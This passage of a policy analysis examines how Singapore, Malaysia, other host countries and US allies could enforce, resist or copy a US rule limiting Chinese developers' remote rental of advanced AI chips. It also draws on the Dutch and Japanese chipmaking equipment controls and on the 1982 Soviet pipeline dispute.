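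In late February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in cases that WorldECR linked to restricted Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accused the men of misleading server suppliers about who would receive the machines. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison, and the charge does not depend on whether any country restricts the chips.

Fraud law applies to a rental only if the company lied to obtain the servers. Suppose a Singapore company tells the server builder in California that no Chinese company will use its machines, when it has already agreed to rent them to the developer in Hangzhou. The police can investigate that lie even though Singapore permits the rental itself. But the company has not lied if it finds the same customer a year after an honest sale, or if the builder never asked who would use the machines. The American due diligence rules therefore help Singapore's prosecutors,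 because they make sellers ask more questions and so collect more answers that may be false.

Singapore's government has confirmed that its Megaspeed investigation looked into "potential false declarations" about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Officials are also checking end users and documents (Wong Pei Ting, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026).

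Two Singapore ministries kept to this position in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 about the new US rule. As quoted in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), they did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to violate other countries' laws, "including export controls". They promised to act against anyone who broke Singapore's own laws, but that promise does not extend to enforcing § 744.24. They were also asking US officials how Singapore companies could keep "trusted access" to the chips.

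Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then went a little further, saying that Singapore could help the United States check how companies use AI chips there (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). If that help included sharing contracts and login records, American officials could learn who was renting the chips.

### Malaysia: a permit for chips that leave the country

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through the country. The trade ministry relied on a catch-all provision in the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers items not on Malaysia's control list. A company must give at least 30 days' notice if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse such an item. Malaysia went further than Singapore by creating a duty in its own law for chips that only the United States had restricted.

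Malaysia's permit requirement deals with smuggling, because it applies when a chip leaves the country or passes through it. A chip that stays in Johor does not need a permit, even if a customer in Hangzhou uses it remotely. The requirement therefore has much the same gap as US law had before November 2026.

Malaysia promised more in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which it signed with the United States in October 2025. It agreed to align with American unilateral export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them. Read broadly, this could require Malaysia to restrict large rentals to Chinese companies. But the agreement binds the government, not data centre operators, so Malaysia would still have to write the restriction into domestic law.

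Critics in Kuala Lumpur called the agreement a surrender of sovereignty, and China's commerce ministry told Malaysia that it had serious concerns. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA, an emergency powers law, did not authorise the tariffs that had led Malaysia to negotiate. The ruling removed much of Malaysia's reason for the bargain and left the agreement's standing in doubt.

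Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nonetheless said that data centre operators should comply with the November rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He planned to inform all 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once the US government had explained them. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he wanted more detail on licensing and on services to third parties, the part of the rule that affects rentals.

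A minister's advice to obey a foreign rule doesn't make breaking the rule an offence. Malaysia may fill that gap with its own law. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that four days before BIS announced the rule, Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips.

### Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and China

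Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her government was "prepared" for the rule and would scrutinise data centres more closely (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). She said she was concerned that Thailand might become a hub for shipping chips on to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect operations and investment, but neither government promised to police chip rentals.

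Brazil has more room to object because its Economic Reciprocity Law has, since April 2025, let the government answer other countries' unilateral trade measures with its own. It also has a large Chinese-linked project to protect. In December 2025, TikTok announced that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (nearly $40 billion) in a data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. TikTok's video feed might qualify for BIS's recommender exemption, but shipping advanced chips to Brazil would still require a separate licence.

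China has long opposed such controls and has threatened companies that carry them out. In May 2025 BIS warned companies around the world about the legal risks of using Huawei's AI chips. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who enforced or helped enforce the measure might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. If Beijing applied the same reasoning to rentals, a provider in Johor that cut off the developer in Hangzhou would obey US law but risk a penalty in China. A provider with no Chinese assets or shareholders could probably ignore that risk.

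Beijing also had a reason for restraint in November 2026. President Trump left for Asia on the day BIS announced the rule, and ABC News reports that he expected to meet Xi Jinping there for the third time that year. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Singapore's statement in *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) without criticising either country.

### What Washington can do about an operator that refuses

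Suppose the provider with 4,000 chips in Johor already serves the developer in Hangzhou, lets the February 2027 deadline pass and never applies for a licence. At the price in Datasection's Osaka contract, the provider earns about $108 million a year from the chips. BIS could impose a fine, but Malaysian courts, like most common-law courts, do not enforce another country's penalties. BIS could collect only from assets that US authorities can reach, and this provider may have none.

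BIS could ask to inspect the site. If the provider refused, Malaysian police could enter only with grounds under Malaysian law. Indonesia has shown that a willing host government can help. Earlier in 2026, in an inquiry the FBI had requested, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Ang, citing the Straits Times, writes that they found unused server racks with the chips missing, which suggested that the chips had never been installed there.

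An inspection in Johor could find empty racks, which are useful evidence of diversion, but it would not show who was renting the chips in full ones. Inspections are inexpensive, but they use up a good deal of goodwill because the host government has to defend letting foreign agents into private premises.

The US government could instead request the provider's records. It can get an American company's records at home, as Commerce did when it asked Nvidia about sales to Megaspeed. To get a customer file held in Johor, US prosecutors would have to ask Malaysia for help under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty. States commonly refuse to search premises or seize papers if the conduct under investigation would not be a crime under their own law. Exporting chips from Malaysia without a permit would be a crime there, but renting them to a customer in Hangzhou probably would not. The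 treaty also covers only criminal matters, so BIS couldn't use it for routine licensing checks.

The host country also needs evidence from Washington. Johari said in November that Malaysia had not received any proof that data centre tenants had re-exported chips in violation of US rules. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. American investigators may be reluctant to share what they know before they bring charges, because a leak could warn the suspects. But if they wait, they lose the help of local police, who could secure the records sooner.

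The Entity List is quicker, because BIS does not need the host's consent to add a name. A listing restricts only the supply of items under US jurisdiction. It does not switch off the 4,000 chips or forbid a Malaysian landlord to house them. However, the day after BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) reported that Malaysia's investment agency was preparing to advise every data centre operator not to host those companies, lease them space or provide them with services. With the host's cooperation, a restriction on supplies could put a company out of business.

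The advice covers only the named companies, and an operator can move its business to a new company. BIS also has to identify the companies and their locations correctly. It listed three of the seven companies under Malaysia, but the Malaysian trade ministry replied that one of them, the Indonesian company PT Megaspeed International, did not operate there.

Listing a company can also upset relations with China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News. The threat of a listing is therefore less credible to operators when Washington and Beijing are trying to get along.

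BIS could also refuse licences for new chips. That would have little effect on the provider in Johor, which already has the chips it needs, but it could affect the many other companies still building data centres. The Business Times reported that only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centres were operating in November 2026.

Banks reacted before BIS had refused anyone. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that on 13 November, three days before the rule came out, banking executives said about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled. This hurt honest projects too, and Nvidia will lose sales if those projects never buy its chips.

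Finally, Washington could restrict imports from Malaysia or penalise it in other ways, as BIS has threatened to do to countries that "tolerate evasion". This would affect the provider only indirectly, by giving the Malaysian government a strong reason to act against it. It would also hurt American companies, because Malaysia does roughly 13 per cent of the world's chip testing and packaging, much of it for them. Washington is unlikely to accept that damage over one rental worth $108 million a year. The threat is more believable against a government that ignores many large rentals after repeated warnings.

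### What the hosts stand to lose

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country approved 86 data centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). They made up 35.2 per cent of all the investment it approved in that period. Approvals are plans, not spending, but few governments would risk a third of their planned investment to protect one tenant.

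Chinese customers account for a large part of the expected demand. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data centre project, now in Shanghai, told Mustaffa that operators might have reserved half of their future electricity for Chinese clients. He thought that up to half of the capacity customers had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new rules. Others in the industry told Mustaffa that the effects would be uneven, since data centres in Malaysia also run social media and online shopping services.

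Some of that capacity might never have been built anyway. The 117 approved data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, more than the roughly 20,000 megawatts that all of Peninsular Malaysia used at its peak in 2024. Mustaffa's source said that operators sign for more electricity than they need to lock in the price, and accept a penalty if they don't use it. So the US rule can't be blamed for every project that investors now cancel.

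The United States was also Malaysia's largest foreign investor across all industries in the same nine months, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore. If Malaysia defied Washington to keep its Chinese tenants, it would risk both that investment and the supply of chips that attracted the tenants.

Singapore has different interests because far more chips are billed through the country than are housed there. In early 2025, the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025) put Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue at about 22 per cent, based on Nvidia's accounts. Most of the chips in those sales went elsewhere. According to Heijmans (2025), a minister told Parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter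 to October 2024.

Singapore could therefore lose some of this transit trade without losing many data centres. Wong said the country could manage the effect on transhipments and that he worried more about chips for Singapore's own companies and data centres (Yeo, 2026, *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*). This gives Singapore a strong reason to help Washington catch smugglers in exchange for easier licences, but less reason to restrict rentals that bring business to local data centres and break no local law.

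### Whether Chinese chips could replace American ones

A host that wanted to escape American controls would need another supplier, and Huawei is the most likely one. Its best-known AI system, the CloudMatrix 384, makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 rack in April 2025:

| | Nvidia GB200 rack | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 |
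| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops |
| Power draw | 145 kilowatts | 559 kilowatts |
| Power per petaflop | 0.8 kilowatts | 1.9 kilowatts |

A data centre could match the speed of Nvidia's chips with Huawei's if it had more than twice the electricity. Software is another obstacle, because most developers write programs for Nvidia's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into repeated failures and gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's to run the model. Chinese chips are therefore a better substitute for running finished models than for training new ones.

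Supply is the tightest limit on replacing Nvidia chips with Huawei's. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If the 615 systems in Alibaba's largest known agreement with Megaspeed are GB200 racks, replacing them would take about 140,000 of those chips, or nearly a quarter of the planned output. Huawei's newer Ascend 950, which it planned to release in 2026, does not solve the problem because, by Huawei's own figures, it has about half the speed of Nvidia's H100 with 8-bit numbers.

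Beijing also wants Chinese developers to get Huawei's chips first. Even if Huawei could spare enough for Malaysia, the Chinese tenants would not come back, because they came to Johor for Nvidia chips they could not buy at home. Chinese developers who are content with Huawei's chips can use them in China.

Washington might react if Malaysian data centres switched to Huawei's chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI servers by 2026. The government distanced itself from the plan within days, after an American official had drawn attention to it. A data centre that switched might also still be subject to US law. In the warning that angered Beijing that month, BIS said Huawei's chips were probably made with American technology, so anyone who used them without authorisation risked breaking the EAR.

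### Compliance or a turn away from American technology

This lack of alternatives is the main reason to expect hosts to comply, and events so far support that prediction. Malaysia told its operators to follow the US rule and shut out the listed companies, and Singapore offered to help with checks. Washington has also begun to offer rewards. Two days after BIS announced the rule, Singapore and the US had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to The Business Times' *US ‘impressed’ with Singapore’s export control cooperation* (2026). An operator that met such a standard could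 hope for faster licences, which would give it a commercial reason to show who its customers were.

CSIS (2025), the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, made the opposite prediction about the longer-term effects of resentment. It argued that it was "naive" to presume that countries in the AI Diffusion Rule's middle tier would meekly accept dependence. They would try to climb into the top tier or drift towards China, and some might form their own bloc. The November rule's exclusion for American companies gives their Malaysian competitors a new grievance.

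Shortages of Chinese chips make a quick switch to them unlikely, but a host country can buy from both China and the US. Malaysia could keep buying Nvidia's chips for its largest data centres and install some of Huawei's for government services, which would make it easier to refuse US demands once Chinese production grew. A second supplier becomes more valuable the more often BIS withholds chips from buyers who have done nothing wrong.

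Host countries can also enforce part of the rule and neglect the rest. They have good reasons to stop smuggling, which breaks their own laws and damages their reputations, but a large rental to a Chinese company breaks no local law and brings in rent, taxes and demand for electricity. Malaysia's proposed monitoring law would show its intentions better than its statements do. If the law requires data centres to count their chips and report any that leave, it will help Washington catch smugglers. To help enforce the limit on remote access, the law would also have to require data centres to name the customers who use the chips.

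## Japan, South Korea and the European Union: whether allies could pass the same rule

A US ally could go further than Singapore or Malaysia and pass its own limit on chip rentals. Its inspectors could then enter data centres that American officials have no right to enter, and its courts could punish providers that BIS cannot reach. Japan is an obvious candidate, because exporters can still send advanced chips there without a licence and Tencent reportedly rents thousands of them in Osaka.

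To match the American rules, an ally would need the power to restrict services, since renting out a chip in Osaka exports nothing from Japan. It would also need powers to name foreign companies that providers must refuse, apply the headquarters test to customers' subsidiaries, and punish breaches. Allen and Goldston (2025) compared allies' export control laws with American law in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a CSIS study, and found that allies could generally control chips and chipmaking equipment if they chose to, but had much narrower powers over services and named companies.

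### Where renting a chip falls under each law

| | Existing power over services | List of foreign end users | What a rental limit would probably need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Weapons-related services; other services to foreigners by special order | Yes, for weapons-related users | A government order |
| South Korea | Weapons-related services | Only names from UN sanctions | A new law |
| Netherlands | What EU law provides | None of its own | A new law or EU sanctions |
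| Germany | What EU law provides, plus a broad power over foreign trade | None of its own | A government order, if EU law allows it |
| European Union | Weapons-related and some military services; any service under sanctions | Only through sanctions | Unanimous sanctions or an amended regulation |

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act covers exports of goods in Article 48 and transfers of controlled technology in Article 25. A customer who rents a chip receives neither. But Article 25 also lets ministers require permission for other services that residents of Japan sell to non-residents. They can do so to fulfil a treaty, to join an international effort for peace, or when the cabinet decides that Japan's security requires it. Japan used this power in 2022 to stop companies from selling accounting and consulting services to Russia.

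Allen and Goldston count only Japan's weapons-related service controls, so Japan may have broader powers than their survey suggests. But those powers cover only sales to non-residents. If a Japanese provider rents its chips to a Japanese intermediary, the sale is between residents, so the government would have to control the intermediary's contract with the foreign customer instead.

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires licences for listed goods and technologies, and for unlisted ones that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Until August 2024 the government could list only what the international export control groups had agreed to control. An amendment now appears to let it add items that a smaller group of countries controls, but this would not cover rentals, because a rental is not an item. A separate law requires approval to export any of 76 "national core technologies".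 That law protects Korean know-how, which a customer does not acquire by renting an Nvidia chip in Seoul.

The European Union's main export control law is *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), known as the Dual-Use Regulation. It defines an export as sending goods out of the EU, or as electronically sending or making available software or technology to a person outside it. The recitals mention the cloud only as a place to which companies transmit controlled software and technology.

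Rentals fit better under "technical assistance", which the regulation defines to include "any other technical service". Even then, a provider in Frankfurt would rarely need an authorisation. It needs one only if its national authority has told it that the listed items involved may be for weapons of mass destruction, for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in illegally exported arms. A provider that already knows of such a use must notify the authority. Neither duty would apply to a rental that a developer in Hangzhou used to train a commercial model.

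The military provision may not cover China. It applies only to countries under an arms embargo that the EU's Council, the UN Security Council or the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe has formally imposed, but the EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration that European leaders made in 1989.

EU members can add national controls under Article 9 of the regulation for reasons of public security, but these apply to exports of items. The Dutch law on strategic services adopts the EU's provisions and goes no further. Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act is broader. It lets the government restrict foreign trade, which it defines to include services, to protect essential security interests. Germany could therefore try to limit rentals by ordinance. But trade policy is an EU responsibility, so Germany would have to defend the ordinance as a security measure.

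### The EU's ban on computing for Russia

The EU has already banned chip rentals to customers in Russia. Its members adopted a 19th package of sanctions in October 2025, which prohibited EU companies from providing certain AI and high-performance computing services from 25 November, according to the law firm Ashurst. Under guidance that the European Commission published in January 2026, the ban covers access to GPUs, computing clusters and shared supercomputers, as well as AI models that customers use online and platforms for training them, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update*. The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act would not cover some of these services.

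The EU could technically write the same ban for China, but sanctions need the agreement of all 27 members. Sanctions also do not directly bind subsidiaries that EU companies incorporate outside the EU, so a German cloud provider could still serve Chinese customers through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The EU is also reviewing the Dual-Use Regulation. In July 2026 the Commission opened a public consultation and said changes might be needed to address new security threats while reducing the burden on businesses, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). The review could lead to a power to control computing services, but probably not soon. The Commission ordered its previous major review in 2011, and the resulting regulation became law ten years later in a much reduced form.

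### Headquarters and penalties

The EU's sanctions on Russia use a different test from BIS's. They apply to customers established in Russia, whoever owns them. The law firm Willkie notes that an EU company needs prior authorisation to provide the restricted services even to its own Russian subsidiary. A Russian company's subsidiary in Dubai is not established in Russia, but an EU provider may not use it to supply computing to Russia indirectly. If the EU copied this test for China, Alibaba could rent chips through its Singapore company, Apex, as long as Apex used them itself.

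A headquarters test would also have to satisfy the EU's internal market rules. Under these, a company formed in one member state generally has the same rights as any other EU company, even if its owners are foreign. In the 2023 *Xella* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for blocking a Hungarian company with a parent in Bermuda from buying a gravel producer. The court accepted that a government could restrict such a company to prevent a genuine and serious threat, but did not think a risk to gravel supplies qualified. A government would have a much stronger case with advanced AI chips, but it would need evidence of the threat to defend a limit on Alibaba's German subsidiary.

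Naming individual companies raises similar problems. Japan's list of foreign end users concerns weapons, and South Korea's denial list follows UN sanctions. The EU has used its Russia sanctions against companies in China and Hong Kong, so it can name Chinese companies when all its members agree. To name Apex for renting chips, the members would have to agree on a reason unrelated to Russia.

Punishment is less of a legal obstacle. Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands can imprison people for serious breaches of export controls. The EU leaves prosecution to its members, but a 2024 directive requires them to treat most sanctions breaches as crimes. For the most serious breaches, the maximum fine for a company must be at least 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €40 million.

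However, the allies have fewer people to find offenders. Allen and Goldston report that BIS's fiscal 2024 budget was $222.4 million, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export control office the following year. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on export controls in 2024 records 270 infringements and 144 penalties across the EU, about five penalties per member. The number of staff had not grown since 2023.

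### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement gives little help

Allies usually base their control lists on agreements with other governments, above all the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members must agree unanimously to add an item and normally get one chance a year. Allen and Goldston estimate that an addition can take up to three years even when conditions are favourable. Conditions are unfavourable now because Russia is a member, and the European Commission has accused it of blocking controls on emerging technologies. Members also agreed in the founding document that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which a limit on customers from China would contradict.

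Even if Russia left, the Wassenaar members would still be agreeing on lists of goods, software and technology. If they listed Nvidia's newest chips, a Dutch company would need a licence to ship them to a customer in Shanghai. The listing would not stop the company from keeping the chips in Rotterdam and renting that customer remote access to them.

Like-minded members have got around Russia on controls for items by promising one another to control the same things and then changing their national lists, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". When Allen and Goldston wrote in March 2025, the EU could not require its members to control chip technology that the international groups had not listed. That limit has since loosened. Updates to the EU list now also reflect commitments that EU countries have made as Wassenaar members to control additional items uniformly, according to the European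 Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on its powers to amend the list. The September 2025 update added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. Governments could make a similar promise about rentals, but each would need a law that let it keep the promise.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came to control chipmaking equipment

The best precedent for such a promise concerns the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon. Japanese companies make many of the other machines a chip factory needs. To keep advanced equipment from China, the United States therefore needed either to get help from the Dutch and Japanese governments or to apply its own law to their companies.

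American officials first sought controls on the most advanced machines. In 2019 they reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the dangers of selling them to China, and the Dutch government imposed limited controls. A 2020 Dutch defence ministry memo mentions an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, which it calls the Netherlands' most important strategic security partner.

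The United States restricted a much wider range of equipment in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls in March 2023, after a reported deal among the three governments. The Japanese controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, nine and eleven months after the American rule. Neither government needed a new statute. Japan used its 1949 act to require licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Dutch used Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation.

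Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stock up. According to a Financial Times analysis of customs data that Allen and Goldston cite, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

A similar delay would do less damage with rentals, because a customer cannot store computing power. Once a limit takes effect, the provider can cut off the customer's access. The customer would keep any models it had already trained. It would probably also sign long contracts beforehand, hoping the government would exempt existing contracts. An ally could prevent this by applying the limit to those contracts after a short notice period, as BIS did.

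The three governments did not publish the terms of their deal, but later American rules favored allies that cooperated. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to more equipment made abroad. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes exemptions and incentives for countries that had adopted similar controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea had not, so the new rules applied to its chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory.

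BIS could make the same offer for rentals. If Japan passed an equivalent limit, a provider in Osaka could get its licence from the Japanese government instead of BIS. But BIS would have to accept that Japanese officials might approve a customer it would have refused.

The equipment controls still left large gaps. Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export licensing, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not stop Dutch and Japanese citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and that it included no equivalent of the Entity List. BIS generally presumed that it should refuse licences, but Reuters reported that Japan would not. The Dutch government insisted that its policy was "country-neutral". About half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment went to China in the first three quarters of 2024, though some of those sales were of older machines that the controls deliberately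 did not cover. The Dutch did extend their licence requirement to less advanced lithography machines in September 2024, and both countries announced further controls in January 2025.

In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese firms responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which did not need the licences. A cloud company could avoid a Japanese limit on remote access in the same way, by serving a customer from a data centre abroad. Datasection already has a contract for one in Sydney, so Japan would have to regulate what its companies' subsidiaries do in other countries or persuade Australia to pass the same limit.

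### Law or political will

Allen and Goldston conclude that allies have "most or all of the legal authorities they would need" to tighten controls on exports related to advanced AI, including services. They put more weight on allies' willingness to act and ability to enforce. The history of export controls on chipmaking equipment supports this emphasis. In early 2024, American officials asked Germany to stop the optics company Carl Zeiss from supplying China with components for advanced chipmaking. The German government was reluctant, although German law already allowed national controls.

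Their conclusion is less convincing for rentals, because they acknowledge that the allies control services only when those services are linked to weapons or certain military uses. They suggest that governments could interpret those powers more broadly, as BIS did in 2022 when it decided that helping China make advanced chips could support weapons of mass destruction. An ally could make the same argument about training large AI models. That interpretation would be harder to defend in court than to announce, because a prosecutor might have to explain how a provider should have recognized a link between a customer's chatbot and a nuclear weapon.

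But governments can find legal powers quickly when they want to. Allied officials told Allen and Goldston that, after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing laws to impose restrictions they had thought would require new ones. The EU's computing ban is a later example. Whether an ally starts work on a rule therefore depends on political will, and its laws determine how long the rule would take and how well it would survive a challenge. A Japanese order might take months. A South Korean statute or a new EU regulation could take years, and customers could move in the meantime.

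Cutting off Russia also cost much less than cutting off China would. Chinese customers bought roughly 60 per cent of South Korea's chip exports in 2022, although that figure includes companies such as Apple that assemble their products in China. China was the largest destination for dual-use goods exported under the EU's individual and general licences in 2024, accounting for 25 per cent of their value.

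China can retaliate against countries that restrict its companies. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of the company's chips, and European carmakers began to run short. The Dutch government suspended the order within about seven weeks. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, and the dispute concerned control of the company, not export policy. But a Dutch minister would surely consider what happened before banning Chinese cloud customers.

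Allies may also doubt that the controls are necessary. Former US officials have said that allied governments "do not see the national or common security justification" for controls aimed specifically at China. Persuading them is harder while American law still allows US data centers to provide the remote access that Washington would be asking Japan to forbid in its own. A Japanese provider could reasonably suspect that its customer would move to an American competitor.

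### What a partial coalition could do

The allies would not all have to act together. The coalition that coordinates export controls against Russia has 39 members: the 27 EU countries, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and five smaller European and Pacific states. According to the European Commission, the members have adopted substantially similar controls without waiting for Wassenaar.

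If the same countries put limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, the limits would cover Tencent's reported rentals in Osaka and Sydney, but not INF Tech's in Jakarta or Alibaba's largest known agreement with Megaspeed. These four rentals involve about 62,000 chips, if Megaspeed's systems are racks of 72 chips each, and only about a quarter of the chips are in those countries. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the business would remain outside them.

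The coalition would still be useful because it would cover countries such as Japan and Australia, where BIS does not license most chip sales and so has the least information. If those governments required providers to report large rentals, the reports would complement BIS's licences for countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. Customers could still turn to countries in neither group, such as India.

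Members could also deal with customers that divide their work among providers, a problem BIS's rule handles badly. If providers had to report rentals of more than 100 chips and governments shared the reports, officials could add up what one developer rented across the coalition. EU members already share their licence refusals, so that an exporter refused in one country cannot easily get a licence for essentially the same deal in another. A shared register of rentals would also have to include deals that nobody had refused, which would make it more useful to investigators but more worrying to customers who wanted their business kept private.

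Coalition members could still apply the same rule differently. The EU can require its members to license an export, but a national government could approve every application it receives. A Chinese developer would soon learn which country approved licences most readily. To prevent this, members would have to agree on when to refuse a licence as well as when to require one. The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls never came with such an agreement.

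## Two disputes in which allies objected: the 1982 pipeline controls and the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

The Dutch and Japanese governments controlled chipmaking equipment under their own laws, after negotiating with Washington. In 1982, the United States acted without its allies' agreement when it ordered companies in Western Europe not to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. The companies' governments told them to deliver anyway, and President Reagan withdrew the order within five months. Allies objected again in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule limited how many American AI chips most countries, including 17 EU members, could buy. The allies played a much smaller part in ending that rule.

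### The pipeline controls of 1982

The pipeline was to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe from 1984, and European companies had contracts to supply its turbines and compressors. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan required a licence to send American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department issued none, so the requirement amounted to an embargo (Cogswell, 1984, *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*). A British company could no longer sell the Soviet Union a turbine that contained rotors from the American company General Electric.

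On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the controls to equipment made by American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and by independent European firms under American licences, even if it contained no American parts. The controls also applied to existing contracts. Companies that obeyed might therefore owe the Soviet Union damages for failing to deliver, while those that disobeyed risked prosecution and losing all their trade with the United States.

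Britain and France ordered their companies to carry on supplying the pipeline. The British government used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets a minister forbid companies to comply with foreign trade measures. The French government requisitioned the services of Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, and a ship carrying the subsidiary's first compressors left Le Havre in late August. The West German government issued no such orders but encouraged firms to honour their contracts. By October, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), French, British, Italian and German companies had defied the ban.

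The Commerce Department responded with denial orders, which cut the companies off from American oil and gas equipment and technology. The orders hurt the companies. Dresser France, for example, lost technical data it relied on when its parent company closed its connection to a computer in Pittsburgh. The US government thus enforced its embargo partly by ending a French company's remote access to an American computer.

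The dispute reached a court in the Netherlands. A French company, CEP, had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones (ground-vibration sensors) from Sensor Nederland for delivery to the Soviet Union. Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V* recounts that Sensor refused to deliver because, as the subsidiary of an American corporation, it had to obey the embargo. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. The judge held that Sensor was a Dutch company regardless of who owned it, and did not see how selling non-American goods to the Soviet Union could have unlawful effects inside the United States. The decision settled little law because it was an urgent ruling by a lower court, but it showed other companies that obeying US controls could put them in breach of contract at home.

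Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November 1982, before American courts could decide whether they were legal. He presented the decision as the result of an allied agreement to coordinate trade with the Soviet Union, including export credits and controls on strategic technology. France immediately denied being a party to the agreement. The existing contracts went ahead, and Soviet gas reached France in early 1984.

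Allied defiance was one of several reasons for the retreat. American manufacturers were losing business, and that summer Reagan had extended an agreement to sell American grain to the Soviet Union. The grain sales made it hard to ask European workers to give up their jobs for the sanctions.

### When a state may regulate conduct abroad

In August 1982 the European Community (1982), the EU's predecessor, sent Washington a detailed legal protest. It started from two principles that states generally accept. The territoriality principle lets a state regulate people and goods within its borders, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its nationals anywhere. The Community argued that a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, the criteria that the International Court of Justice had confirmed in *Barcelona Traction*. By those criteria, the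 French subsidiary of a Texan company was French.

The Community also said that goods and technology "do not have any nationality". If that is right, the United States has no jurisdiction over an Nvidia chip once it reaches Johor, even though the chip contains American technology. The Dutch judge did not have to decide that question, because Sensor's geophones were not American goods. Many governments now tolerate American controls on reexports, and their companies apply for the licences, but this does not mean that those governments accept the legal basis for the controls.

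Two other grounds for regulating conduct abroad are more disputed. The effects doctrine covers conduct that has direct, foreseeable and substantial effects inside the state's territory. The protective principle lets a state forbid acts that threaten its security, if states with developed legal systems generally treat such acts as crimes. The Community replied that Reagan had not claimed a threat to security, since he had used the foreign policy section of the Export Administration Act rather than its national security section. BIS justifies its chip controls on national security grounds, so it has a better argument than Reagan had. That argument is still open to challenge because renting computers to a commercial AI developer is not a crime in most countries.

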